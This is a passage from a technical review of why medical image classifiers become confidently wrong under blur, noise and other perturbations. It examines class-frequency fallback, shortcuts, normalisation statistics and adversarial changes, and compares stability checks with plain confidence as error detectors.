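A rise in confidence that remains after the checks on averaging can have several causes, which need different repairs. One model may default to "normal" when detail disappears while another mistakes noise for a rash, yet average confidence on the errors can rise by the same amount in both. To tell these faults apart, the tester needs to know which class gains probability, on which images, and what happens inside the network.

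### Lost evidence and class frequencies

A classifier trained on unequal classes also learns how common each class is. OCTMNIST, the set of small retinal scans that Kalita and Singh used, has four classes. In the training images, 47.2% of scans are normal, 34.4% show abnormal new blood vessels, 10.5% show swelling caused by diabetes, and 8.0% show drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. For a well-trained classifier, the odds between two classes are roughly the ratio of their frequencies multiplied by how much better the image fits one than the other:

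$$\frac{p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{drusen}}} = \frac{0.472}{0.080} \times \frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{normal})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{drusen})}$$

The first factor is 5.9. Suppose that a scan with drusen fits "drusen" 3.9 times as well as "normal", and that the image clearly rules out the other two diseases. The odds are then about 1.5 to 1 in favour of "normal", so the classifier wrongly predicts "normal" with a confidence of 0.60. If blur erases the deposits, the image fits both classes equally well. The odds then rise to 5.9 to 1, and confidence in the wrong answer rises to 0.855.

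This depends on the blur leaving enough detail to rule out the other two diseases. If the blur erased all detail, the four probabilities would return to the training frequencies, and confidence in "normal" would fall from 0.60 to 0.47. With several classes, losing some of the evidence can therefore raise confidence even when losing all of it would lower confidence.

A yes-no classifier for a rare finding falls back on a much more confident answer when the image gives it little evidence. In the NIH-CXR14 chest X-rays that *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* used for training, 3.1% of images show a collapsed lung. A network that had learned only this frequency would give every patient a probability of 0.969 for "no collapse". If a network missed a collapse with a confidence of 0.70, its confidence could rise most of the way to 0.97 as the signs of collapse faded, unless the developers had reweighted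 the classes.

Under this mechanism, the predicted probability of a class converges on one value, from above for some images and from below for others. In the two-class drusen example, the probability of "normal" for a clear healthy scan drops from 0.99 towards 0.855 as blur is added. For a correctly detected drusen scan, the model's confidence first falls, then its prediction flips to "normal", and its confidence rises again as the blur gets stronger.

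It is debatable whether this is a fault. If the clinic's patients resemble the training set and the blur has removed every sign that separates the two classes, 85.5% of such scans are normal and the confidence is correct, but the model still misses the patients with drusen. On a test set with equal classes, its confidence would still be 0.855, but its predictions would be right only half the time.

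#### Do networks really fall back this way?

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the best general evidence. They trained networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training set to varying degrees. The more easily a separate model could tell the test data from the training data, the closer the networks' outputs came to the constant output that minimises the training loss. For an ordinary classifier, that output gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

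Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a matrix of weights that produces large outputs for only a few directions. Features of training images lie mostly along those directions, while features of unfamiliar images lie partly outside them, so the product is smaller. This reduction accumulates from layer to layer, until the output depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the image. When they calculated what the last layers would produce from the biases alone, the result was close to the class frequencies in the training data.

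This evidence supports the mechanism but does not yet show that it raises confidence. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have classes of nearly equal size, so on those datasets a return to the training frequencies looks the same as a general loss of confidence. The paper's prediction that confidence falls on unfamiliar images is reasonable for ten equally common classes, but for a finding present in 3% of patients, the same mechanism should produce a very confident "no".

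*Answer or Defer?* examined weak evidence by comparing small and large tumours on unperturbed brain MRI. The eight models found between 3% and 46% of the smallest tumours, which had an area of 0.25 to 1 cm² on the slice. Most found many more of the large ones, yet their stated confidence hardly changed. Qwen3.6-27B's detection rate nearly doubled from the smallest tumours to the largest, while its mean confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. So confidence can stay high when there is little to see. But a stated score need not follow training frequencies, and part of even the small rise in confidence may come from the model switching from "no" to "yes" answers.

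#### The retinal scan experiments

Kalita and Singh turned to class frequencies to explain why so many wrong predictions on OCTMNIST stayed the same under perturbation. For each model, they calculated a gap by subtracting its mean consistency score from its accuracy. The score is the average of two quantities: the share of six mild perturbations that leave the predicted label unchanged, and 1 minus the mean absolute change in confidence. A large negative gap means that many predictions are wrong but stable.

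They first suspected the training method. Most of their networks used features learned from everyday photographs, with only a final layer trained on the scans. If poor adaptation to the scans caused the stable errors, more training should have removed them.

| Network and training | Accuracy, test | Labels kept | Gap, test images (equal classes) | Gap, validation images (training frequencies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
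| ResNet-18, final layer only, 5 epochs | 62.9% | 91.3% | −0.301 | −0.128 |
| ResNet-18, final layer only, up to 30 epochs | 62.2% | 91.7% | −0.310 | −0.124 |
| ResNet-18, all layers fine-tuned | 74.2% | 87.7% | −0.156 | −0.021 |
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch on scans | 75.3% | 95.3% | −0.206 | −0.078 |
| MobileNetV2, final layer only, 5 epochs | 65.1% | 91.8% | −0.281 | −0.098 |
| MobileNetV2, all layers fine-tuned | 73.9% | 81.3% | −0.123 | +0.002 |

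Training the final layer for longer made no difference to the gap. Fine-tuning all layers roughly halved it, but it stayed below −0.10 in all 33 runs of these experiments. The network trained from scratch, without any photographs, still had a gap of −0.206. At the point in training when it was about as accurate as the first network in the table, its gap was −0.331, slightly worse than that network's. Features learned from photographs are therefore not the main explanation, although each of these matched comparisons uses only a single point in training.

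The last column suggested that the difference in class frequencies between the training and test images was another cause. The gap nearly vanished for the fine-tuned networks on the validation images, which have the same class frequencies as the training images. The test images have equal numbers of each class, so drusen make up 25% of them instead of 8%. The ResNet-18 in the first row recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and fine-tuning raised this to 33%. Its wrong answers on drusen were as stable as its other answers.

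To test this, Kalita and Singh corrected the saved logits for the difference in frequencies, without retraining anything:

$$z'_k = z_k + \log \pi^{\text{test}}_k - \log \pi^{\text{train}}_k$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$. The correction adds 1.14 to the drusen logit and subtracts 0.64 from the normal one. This changes the prediction for the invented scan from "normal" at 0.60 to a correct "drusen" at about 0.80. Averaged over the 33 runs, the share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%, and the gap shrank by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162. With test frequencies estimated from unlabelled scans instead of the true ones, the gap shrank only to −0.224.

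They then created the problem on purpose by training the final layer of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs with most of the birds and cats removed. They tested it on equal numbers of images from each class.

| Birds and cats kept in training | Recognised in the test | Labels kept under perturbation | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 87% | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 48% | 81% | −0.101 | −0.070 |
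| 2% | 9% | 82% | −0.175 | −0.083 |

The third column covers only birds and cats. At 2%, the network misclassified nine out of ten of these images, but its answers were nearly as stable as before.

These experiments are convincing evidence that unequal classes produce stable errors. They don't show that confidence rose on those errors, because Kalita and Singh measured stability and the absolute change in confidence, not its direction. The gap is also determined mostly by the error rate. As they point out, it equals the mean instability minus the error rate (0.070 − 0.371 for the first network in the table), so any correction that fixes errors shrinks it, whatever happens to confidence. Even with matching frequencies, the networks with only a new final layer had a gap of about −0.10 to −0.13, which Kalita and Singh don't explain.

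#### Checking for a fallback

Testers can also apply this correction to perturbed images. They subtract the log training frequencies from the logits, which makes all classes equally likely in advance, and then check the probabilities at the strongest blur. If the blur has only removed the evidence the model uses, the corrected probabilities should be nearly equal. In the drusen example, the corrected prediction would start as a correct "drusen" at 0.80 and fall to 0.50, even though the log-odds move by the same 1.37 as before. If the corrected probabilities still favour "normal", something other than class frequencies is causing this.

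A second test is to give the model an image with no content. *Just how sure are you?* uses a black image, which removes all visual evidence but keeps the form of the input. If the model falls back on the class frequencies in its training data, its output for the black image should be close to them. However, a black image is unlike any blurred scan, so a very strongly blurred scan is a useful additional control.

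Training the same network twice with different class proportions would settle whether class frequencies cause the rise. They do if blur raises confidence in "normal" when normal scans are common in the training data, and in "drusen" when drusen are common. The experiment with birds and cats did half of this and would need a signed measure of confidence to complete it.

### Perturbed images that resemble another class

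A perturbation can also add something that the model treats as a sign of disease. In *Assessing Robustness of Deep learning Methods in Dermatological Workflow*, Mishra, Imaizumi and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to sort patients' own photographs of their skin into ten conditions. They changed up to 5% of the pixels to black or white, with three black pixels for every white one. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 68.3%, and predictions drifted towards acne, blister and wheal (a raised, itchy swelling). For example, the model labelled one photograph of an ulcer as acne. Blur lowered accuracy to 74.9%, with a weaker drift.

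When Mishra and colleagues tested a similar network on photographs from another collection, without any added noise, its predictions again favoured acne and blister. This is evidence against the explanation that black dots look like acne. Unfamiliar skin photographs in general may end up with these two labels, and only the drift towards wheal seems specific to the perturbations. Acne was the largest of the ten classes, at 13%, but class frequencies can't explain the whole drift, because wheal was the rarest, with 636 of the 7,259 photographs. The study reports labels but not confidence, so the network's confidence in these predictions is unknown.

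Training on noisy photographs raised accuracy on noisy test images to 80.9%, so the network could learn to ignore some of the dots. The same training lowered accuracy on clean images to 75.6%.

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from everyday photographs. Under the heaviest artificial fog, a network labelled 25.5% of ImageNet photographs "geyser", although the true share was 0.2%. The thousand classes are nearly equal in size, so training frequencies can't explain this preference, but fog's resemblance to steam might. Moderate noise produced almost no preference for any class, so the effect depends on the perturbation.

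A similar skew occurs in pathology without any artificial change. A network trained on lymph-node tissue from one hospital classified 15.0% of another hospital's patches as tumour, when 50.4% were. At a third hospital, it classified 37.2% as tumour, when 50.2% were. Nielen and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the network's feature space, where the new hospital's tumour patches cross a fixed decision boundary and mix with the normal ones. This can happen even if nothing in the stain looks like healthy tissue to a pathologist. If about half of the first hospital's patches were also tumour, the training frequencies are probably not responsible.

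Confidence could rise in this case because a patch that lies deep inside the wrong region has a large margin. Under a fallback, features should instead shrink and the output should approach the constant answer. Kang and colleagues saw this difference in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blur shrank the network's features and moved its estimates towards the constant answer. Impulse noise enlarged the features and raised the age estimates, possibly because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

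The effect of a perturbation on confidence can also depend on the architecture. In *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) tracked mean confidence on three sets of photographs as they increased the strength of each perturbation. In ResNet-50, confidence fell almost steadily with blur and darkening, with rank correlations of at least 0.90 in magnitude. With noise, the correlations were only 0.05, −0.24 and −0.29. But a VGG19 network trained on one of these sets, which contained photographs of birds, lost confidence at every step of added noise. These averages include both right and wrong answers, so they don't isolate errors, but they suggest that a result from one network may not hold for another.

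The tester can check for a class-like artefact by adding the perturbation to images without disease, such as healthy skin or a plain grey field. If the dots alone raise the logit for acne relative to the others, they are pushing the prediction toward acne. The tester should also check whether the perturbation raises the score of the same class on images from many true classes. For noise, the tester can also apply a light smoothing filter, which removes the dots but keeps larger shapes. If the prediction returns to its original class and the extra confidence disappears, the noise was probably responsible.

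### Shortcuts that survive the perturbation

Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" contain one. A network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. This matters clinically because untreated patients, who have no drain, most need an alert.

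A drain is a thick, bright tube, so it can stay visible after a blur that erases the thin line of a collapsed lung. Suppose that a drain adds 2.0 to the logit for "collapsed lung" and that the visible texture of a re-expanded lung subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5, so the network gives a false alarm with a confidence of 0.62. If blur removes the texture but not the drain, the logit rises to 2.0 and the confidence to 0.88. Confidence can also rise on a missed case. If the absence of a drain contributes −2.0 and the thin line +1.0, the network misses the collapse with a confidence of 0.73, which rises to 0.88 when blur removes the line.

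These numbers are invented, and direct evidence for the pattern is thin. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues) attached 17 simple classifiers to successive stages of the image network in MedCLIP, a medical model trained on X-rays and text. In the later stages, confidence was higher for patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung than for patients with neither. This is consistent with the network using the drain as a shortcut, and with earlier work in which small artificial marks affected the later layers.

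However, the study defines confidence as the distance of the probability from 0.5. For a patient without a collapse, a correct prediction of 0.3 and a wrong prediction of 0.7 get the same score, so the result doesn't show that drains made the wrong answers more confident. The drain labels were also unreliable. Another model had assigned them for patients without a collapse, and three of the five images the researchers inspected contained a drain despite a "no drain" label. The final classifier's AUC differed little between images with drains (0.840) and without (0.812).

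A network can also use the type of scanner as a shortcut. In the training X-rays that the same study took from PadChest, a Spanish collection, collapsed lungs were nearly eight times as common in images from Philips machines (219 of 34,439) as in images from another make (29 of 34,683). If the network had learned this difference, a perturbation that made the image texture resemble a Philips scan could raise the predicted probability of a collapsed lung for every patient. But the test set contained only four collapsed lungs from the other make, so the study couldn't establish whether the network used the difference.

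A plausible shortcut may turn out to have no effect. *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI* (2026) tested whether a network for kidney lesions relied on the stain of the slide. The researchers added a second output that predicted the stain, and varied whether training rewarded or penalised correct stain predictions. The results for lesions did not change significantly. A heavy penalty did raise the network's uncertainty about lesions from about 0.06 to about 0.5, without making it more accurate. The test can't rule out every use of the stain, but it is a good reason to measure a suspected shortcut before trying to remove it.

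For drains, the measurement needs four versions of each X-ray: clean and blurred with the drain visible, and clean and blurred with the drain covered by matching texture. If confidence in the wrong answer rises under blur only when the drain is visible, the drain is the likely cause. Covering an equal area elsewhere in the image controls for the effect of the patch. Unlike adding a drain, covering one doesn't raise doubts about the correct label, as long as the patch doesn't hide the edge of the lung.

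### Growing logits and outdated normalisation

The remaining causes have less to do with the disease than with the arithmetic of the network. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks, confidence approaches 1 as the input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction. These networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. They divide the space of possible images into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels. If we multiply an image $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on,

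$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for class $k$. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to $\alpha$. If a two-class margin equals $0.5\alpha$, confidence is 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.88 at 4 and 0.993 at 10, and the image shows nothing new.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum. They therefore also measured how far they had to scale random noise before ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour images. When they clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, the networks still had a confidence above 95% on about 99% or more of the images.

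This is relevant to brightness tests because multiplying an X-ray by 1.9 and clipping it is the same operation with a small factor. With a factor that small, I don't expect the theorem alone to explain much.

Real images also differ from random noise, and all four networks were less confident on unscaled noise than on real test images. Kang and colleagues found that features shrank rather than grew as they rotated digits or added noise to photographs. This is compatible with features growing as pixel values become ever larger, because the corrupted images stayed within the normal pixel range.

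A sweep of brightness or contrast can distinguish growing logits from a fallback. If the logits are growing, the gaps between all the classes should widen roughly in proportion to the scaling factor, with little change in their order. In a fallback, the gaps should move towards those of a blank image. The tester should also check how the software prepares its input, because some pipelines rescale every image to the same mean and spread, which cancels a change of brightness except for any clipping.

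#### Stored averages that no longer fit

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep features on a standard scale. During training, the layer records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature $h$. In use, it applies these stored values to every new image:

$$h' = a\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from training. If a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean X-rays, and noise raises its mean to 3, the standardised feature averages 1 instead of 0. If later layers treat high values as a sign of pneumonia, every noisy X-ray moves towards "pneumonia", including those the network had already mislabelled as pneumonia.

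To test for this, the tester recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on perturbed images without changing the weights. If the rise disappears, the stored values were probably responsible. These images need the same mix of diagnoses as the training data, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on it. Repeating the calculation with clean images shows how much recalculation alone changes the results.

*Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) compares these statistics layer by layer between the training images and new batches of cell images, which can locate the layer where a shift begins. The paper also shows that recalculated statistics depend on the quality of the batch, so the method needs a large and varied batch and can't reliably handle one image at a time. Networks with stored statistics produce the same output for an image regardless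 of batch size.

Outdated statistics can't explain skewed predictions in general. The pathology network that Nielen and colleagues tested uses group normalisation, which calculates new statistics for each image, yet it still labelled far too few patches as tumour. Kang and colleagues found that features shrank similarly in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation.

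#### Models that adapt during use

Some systems adjust their normalisation layers on incoming images to make their own predictions more certain. This method, called entropy minimisation, needs no labels, so it can raise confidence in wrong answers as easily as in right ones. At one hospital, adaptation reduced the share of patches that the pathology network called tumour from 15.0% to 0%. At the other, where the initial skew was milder, adaptation helped, raising the share from 37.2% to 47.6%. On photographs with heavy fog, it raised the share labelled "geyser" from 25.5% to 99.3%.

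A perturbation test can trigger this by accident if the model adapts to one batch and carries the changes over to the next. Running the test with adaptation switched off, and restoring the original model before every perturbation, shows whether adaptation contributed.

### Changes chosen to mislead

A worst-case search can make a network both wrong and very confident. Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how well confidence separated clean images from attacked ones. The AUROC, which would be 0.5 for guessing, was 0.370 when the attack could change each colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255, 0.105 with 4 steps and 0.023 with 8. With 8 steps, a random attacked image therefore had higher confidence than a random clean one about 98% of the time, so a rule that trusts confident predictions would have favoured the attacked images.

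Hein and colleagues found the same with larger allowed perturbations. Ordinary networks had a mean confidence of at least 0.999 on attacked images in all four of their datasets. In a classifier of handwritten digits, Kang and colleagues found that attacked images produced larger internal features than clean ones and outputs farther from the class frequencies in the training data. This is the opposite of a fallback, in which outputs move toward those frequencies.

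None of this explains a rise under a fixed blur or a random draw of noise, since nobody chose those changes to suit the model. But a tester can introduce selection unintentionally. Drawing noise 300 times and reporting only the draw with the highest wrong confidence is a weak search. The right comparison is with random changes of the same size. If those leave confidence roughly unchanged, the rise depends on the choice of change and is little evidence of how ordinary image faults affect the model.

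### Matching patterns to causes

Several causes can act together. For example, blur may erase a lesion, leave a drain visible and shift the stored averages. If a test removes half of the rise, the cause it targets contributes but may not be the only one. A sensible order is to start with the checks that need only saved logits, then run those that need new images, and retrain the network last.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Deciding test |
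|---|---|---|
| Lost evidence and class frequencies | Outputs converge on the training frequencies; common classes gain; features shrink | Retrain with different class proportions and see whether the favoured class changes |
| Artefact that resembles a class | One class gains on images of many true classes, even if it is rare | Add the artefact to healthy or blank images; remove it with a suitable filter |
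| Surviving shortcut | Confidence rises mainly on images where the shortcut supports the wrong answer | Compare clean and blurred images with the shortcut visible and covered |
| Growing logits | Gaps between all classes widen as brightness or contrast increases | Vary the scaling factor and plot the gaps against it |
| Outdated normalisation statistics | Features shift in the same direction on most images, starting at a particular layer | Recalculate the statistics on perturbed images without changing the weights |
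| Adaptation during use | Confidence rises over successive batches and one class takes over | Switch adaptation off and restore the original model before each perturbation |
| Change chosen to mislead | Very high confidence after a tiny change; features often grow | Compare with random changes of the same size |

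## Using perturbation results to catch and reduce confident errors

Finding out why confidence rises on wrong predictions takes time, and fixing the cause takes longer. Until the cause is fixed, a hospital needs a warning when a scan has probably been misclassified. Perturbations seem to provide this warning without a reference diagnosis. The software alters the new scan slightly, runs the classifier again and sends the case to a person if the prediction changes.

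Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) described an early version of this idea in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*. They showed pairs of everyday photographs, one classified correctly and one wrongly, with almost the same softmax confidence. When they mirrored, blurred or recoloured the photographs, the probabilities barely moved for the correctly classified one but fluctuated for the misclassified one. They then used labelled examples of right and wrong answers to train a small network to predict, from the outputs for all the altered copies, whether the original answer was wrong.

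Flagging images whose label changes under perturbation is a poor way to catch persistent errors, because these keep the same label when the image changes. Its value for other errors depends on how well it detects them compared with the confidence score, which the hospital already has.

### Stability against plain confidence

Kalita and Singh made this comparison with their six mild perturbations. For image $i$, their consistency score averages label stability $S_i$, the share of perturbations that keep the predicted class, with 1 minus the confidence deviation $D_i$ defined earlier:

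$$C_i = \tfrac{1}{2}S_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D_i)$$

If five of six perturbations keep the label and confidence moves by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90)/2 = 0.87. A persistent error that keeps its label all six times while its confidence rises by 0.09 scores 0.955, so the wrong answer is rated as more trustworthy.

The table gives the error-detection AUROC for four convolutional networks, each with frozen ImageNet features and a newly trained final layer. This AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one.

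| Dataset | Label stability | Consistency score | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.883 |
| STL-10 | 0.766 | 0.918 | 0.950 |
| Intel-Scene | 0.683 | 0.861 | 0.892 |
| OCTMNIST | 0.616 | 0.693 | 0.778 |
| Average | 0.700 | 0.819 | 0.876 |

Plain confidence did better than the consistency score on every dataset, with the largest gaps on CIFAR-10 and the retinal scans. The consistency score needs seven runs of the network per image instead of one, and it took 8 to 15 times as long on the test computer. Kalita and Singh also tried other weights and other definitions of confidence deviation, but the best version reached only 0.833. Confidence also did better with vision transformers, scoring 0.891 compared with 0.855 for consistency.

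Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, which matter more here, label stability had an average AUROC of 0.508, about the same as guessing. The consistency score reached 0.692 and the margin 0.773. Each run had only about 15 errors in this range, so a single run would be weak evidence, but the average across runs provides no evidence that label stability can be used to find errors missed by confidence scores.

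### Why flips mostly repeat the margin

A short inequality explains the result. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes that a perturbation makes to the logits, and $\gamma$ the clean margin. If the perturbation flips the prediction, then

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2 .$$

To prove it, call the original class $a$ and the class that overtakes it $b$. On the clean image, the logit of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ by at least $\gamma$, because $\gamma$ is the gap between the logit of $a$ and the next highest. After the perturbation, the logit of $b$ is at least as high as that of $a$, so $\gamma \le \Delta_b - \Delta_a$. This difference is at most $|\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$, which is at most $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2}$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Adding the squared changes of the other classes cannot make the root smaller.

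In the three-class X-ray example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the margin is 1, so the logits must move a distance of at least 0.71 to flip the prediction. Lowering "normal" by 0.5 and raising "bacterial pneumonia" by 0.5 is just enough.

A flip therefore depends on the margin and on how the logits move. The clean output already contains the margin, so stability can add information only if right and wrong predictions with the same clean logits move differently. The matched comparison described earlier showed almost no such difference. At similar margins, the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of only 0.515, and it beat chance in 37 of 84 runs. On clean images, checking for flips is mostly a slow and noisy way to measure the margin.

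The inequality also makes it possible to certify new images without perturbing them. A tester perturbs a set of unlabelled images, records the largest movement for each, multiplies it by $\sqrt{2}$ and takes roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold. The software can then certify any new image whose margin exceeds the threshold. If the new images come from the same source as the old ones, the chance that an image is both certified and flips is at most 5%. The observed rate was no higher than 0.3% in any run. The rule certified 23% of images, and 98.9% of those were classified correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest.

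This guarantee is only that a prediction will not flip, so it also covers wrong predictions that stay the same. It certified at most 0.8% of the corrupted images.

### The exception under noise

Stability should help when the confidence score itself is distorted, and Kalita and Singh found that it did under noise. On small photographs with four kinds of noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blur was the most useful single perturbation, and a score from blur alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that depended on the noise tends to change.

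The consistency score alone needs no labelled images. But it did worse than the margin on blurred photographs, so a hospital would have to know which fault it was dealing with before choosing a score. The natural solution is to combine the consistency score with confidence, but setting the weights requires labelled examples, and the gain depended heavily on which examples were used.

| Labelled images used to set the weights | Gain in AUROC on noisy photographs |
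|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, without any noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |

A radiology department could collect examples of grainy low-dose images in advance if it knows it will receive them, but it could not do this for an unexpected fault. Nobody has shown the same gain on medical images, where a blur might also erase the finding the classifier is meant to detect.

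Deliberate attacks are a second exception. For the weakest attack, the consistency score separated clean from attacked photographs with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. An attacker who knew about the check could push the score below 0.1, but few of those attacks still changed the prediction.

### Unstable chest X-rays and high confidence

A study of chest X-rays seems to contradict this. In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) rotated each of 42,918 test images by 15° and 30° in both directions. They passed the rotated copies through RAD-DINO, a network pre-trained on chest X-rays, and added up how far its internal features moved. They then divided the images into four roughly equal groups, from most to least stable, and tested three classifiers on four findings.

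According to the paper's summary, recall for patients with the disease was 0.25 to 0.30 lower in the least stable quarter than in the more stable groups, although the gap was closer to 0.15 for some combinations. The least stable quarter also had the highest mean confidence. Shu and colleagues conclude that rotation reveals overconfident predictions that ordinary confidence scores do not reveal.

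The paper's tables suggest another explanation. The next table shows the pleural effusion results for the classifier built on RAD-DINO. The last two rows were calculated for this report from the paper's confidence averages, precision and recall, and are approximate because those figures are rounded.

| | Second most stable quarter | Third quarter | Least stable quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
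| AUROC for the finding | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Mean confidence, all images | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.906 |
| Mean confidence, patients with effusion | 0.801 | 0.795 | 0.781 |
| Mean confidence, patients without | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.915 |
| Share of patients with effusion | 30% | 21% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 83% | 94% |

Few patients in the least stable quarter had an effusion, and the classifier was right about most of those who didn't. It was more accurate in this quarter than in the other two groups, and its accuracy exceeded its mean confidence, so it was slightly underconfident on average. Its accuracy in this quarter also exceeded its mean confidence for the other three findings. These patients were younger, averaging 54 years compared with 65 in the most stable quarter, which fits a group with less disease.

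Low recall and high AUROC can occur together because a shift in the whole group's scores changes which patients cross the fixed threshold of 0.5 but not how they are ranked, as in the brightness example earlier. Shu and colleagues tried to rule out differences in disease frequency as the cause of the gap in recall by resampling the groups to the same share of sick patients, but the gap remained. It was bound to remain because recall is calculated only from the sick patients, so changing the number of healthy ones does not affect it.

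The study does not show how confident the classifier was when it missed an effusion, because the study reports mean confidence by true label, which combines detected and missed effusions. Recall was 0.61 and mean confidence on images with effusions was 0.781, so mean confidence on the missed ones could have been anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

Missing four effusions in ten is still a serious fault, and a flag that finds such a group without labels could be useful. But the flag came from a separate network's features under rotations of up to 30°, far more than a patient would lean, and the study never compares it with confidence as a detector of individual errors. A direct test would check whether the flag separates correct from incorrect predictions among images with the same predicted answer and margin.

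### At another hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) made such a comparison in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on images from the NIH, Stanford (CheXpert) and two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR). Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions. The main analysis covers flags, which are the findings a network called present. About half to two-thirds of the flags were wrong.

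The table shows how well two warning signs separated correct flags from false ones. The first was the margin, measured here as the distance in log-odds from the decision threshold. The second was agreement between the predictions for the X-ray and for its mirror image.

| Network and test site | Margin | Mirror agreement | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.646 |
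| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.625 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.669 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.664 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.676 |

The margin was better in five of the six rows and nearly tied in the other. The combined score, whose weights Chapagai and colleagues set at the NIH, did worse than the margin alone in Hanoi. This supports Kalita and Singh's result on medical images and in new hospitals, though only for one rather crude perturbation. Both networks had also seen mirrored X-rays in training, which may have made their predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image agree too easily. A set of blurs and brightness changes could do better.

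The margin also helped only modestly to identify false flags. Keeping only the half of the convolutional network's flags with the largest margins reduced the share of false flags in Hanoi from 57% to 42%.

The study was mainly about saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Many hospitals and developers hope that doctors will notice when the coloured area is in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues measured how concentrated the colour was on the chest. Adding this measure to the margin and mirror agreement never raised the AUROC for flags by more than about 0.01, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, it lowered the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646, because concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors at the NIH but went with fewer in Hanoi. A false alarm usually rests on strong evidence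 inside the chest, just as a correct one does, so its map looks equally plausible.

*SpatialUQ* (Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier's prediction for a whole chest X-ray with its average prediction for five enlarged crops. By contrast with the other results, disagreement between the two detected failures better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.784 against 0.401. However, a crop is not a perturbation in the sense used here, because it can cut the diseased area out of the image. The comparison also puts confidence at a disadvantage, because the classifier answers 14 yes-or-no questions and the study uses the largest of the 14 probabilities as its confidence. A healthy patient with a probability of 0.05 for every disease therefore counts as a very low-confidence case, although the classifier is 95% sure of each "no".

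In that study, a "failure" is any image in the quarter with the largest squared error over all findings, and it need not include a wrong diagnosis. Entropy, another simple score, had an AUROC of 0.177. Reversing its direction would give 0.823, better than the crops, but a hospital would need labelled images to know to reverse it. On everyday photographs with a single correct class, confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 to 0.923, and the crops reached at most 0.717.

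### Training on perturbed images

Since stability checks add so little, reducing the errors themselves is more promising. The usual method is to include perturbed images in the training set. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained ten network designs on chest X-rays and ten on breast ultrasound images. They perturbed half of the training images, applying noise, contrast changes, blur, rotation and tilt to a tenth of the set each. On test images with random mixtures of these changes, error rates fell by 0.099 for X-rays and 0.052 for ultrasound. Performance on clean X-rays suffered little as long as most training images were unperturbed.

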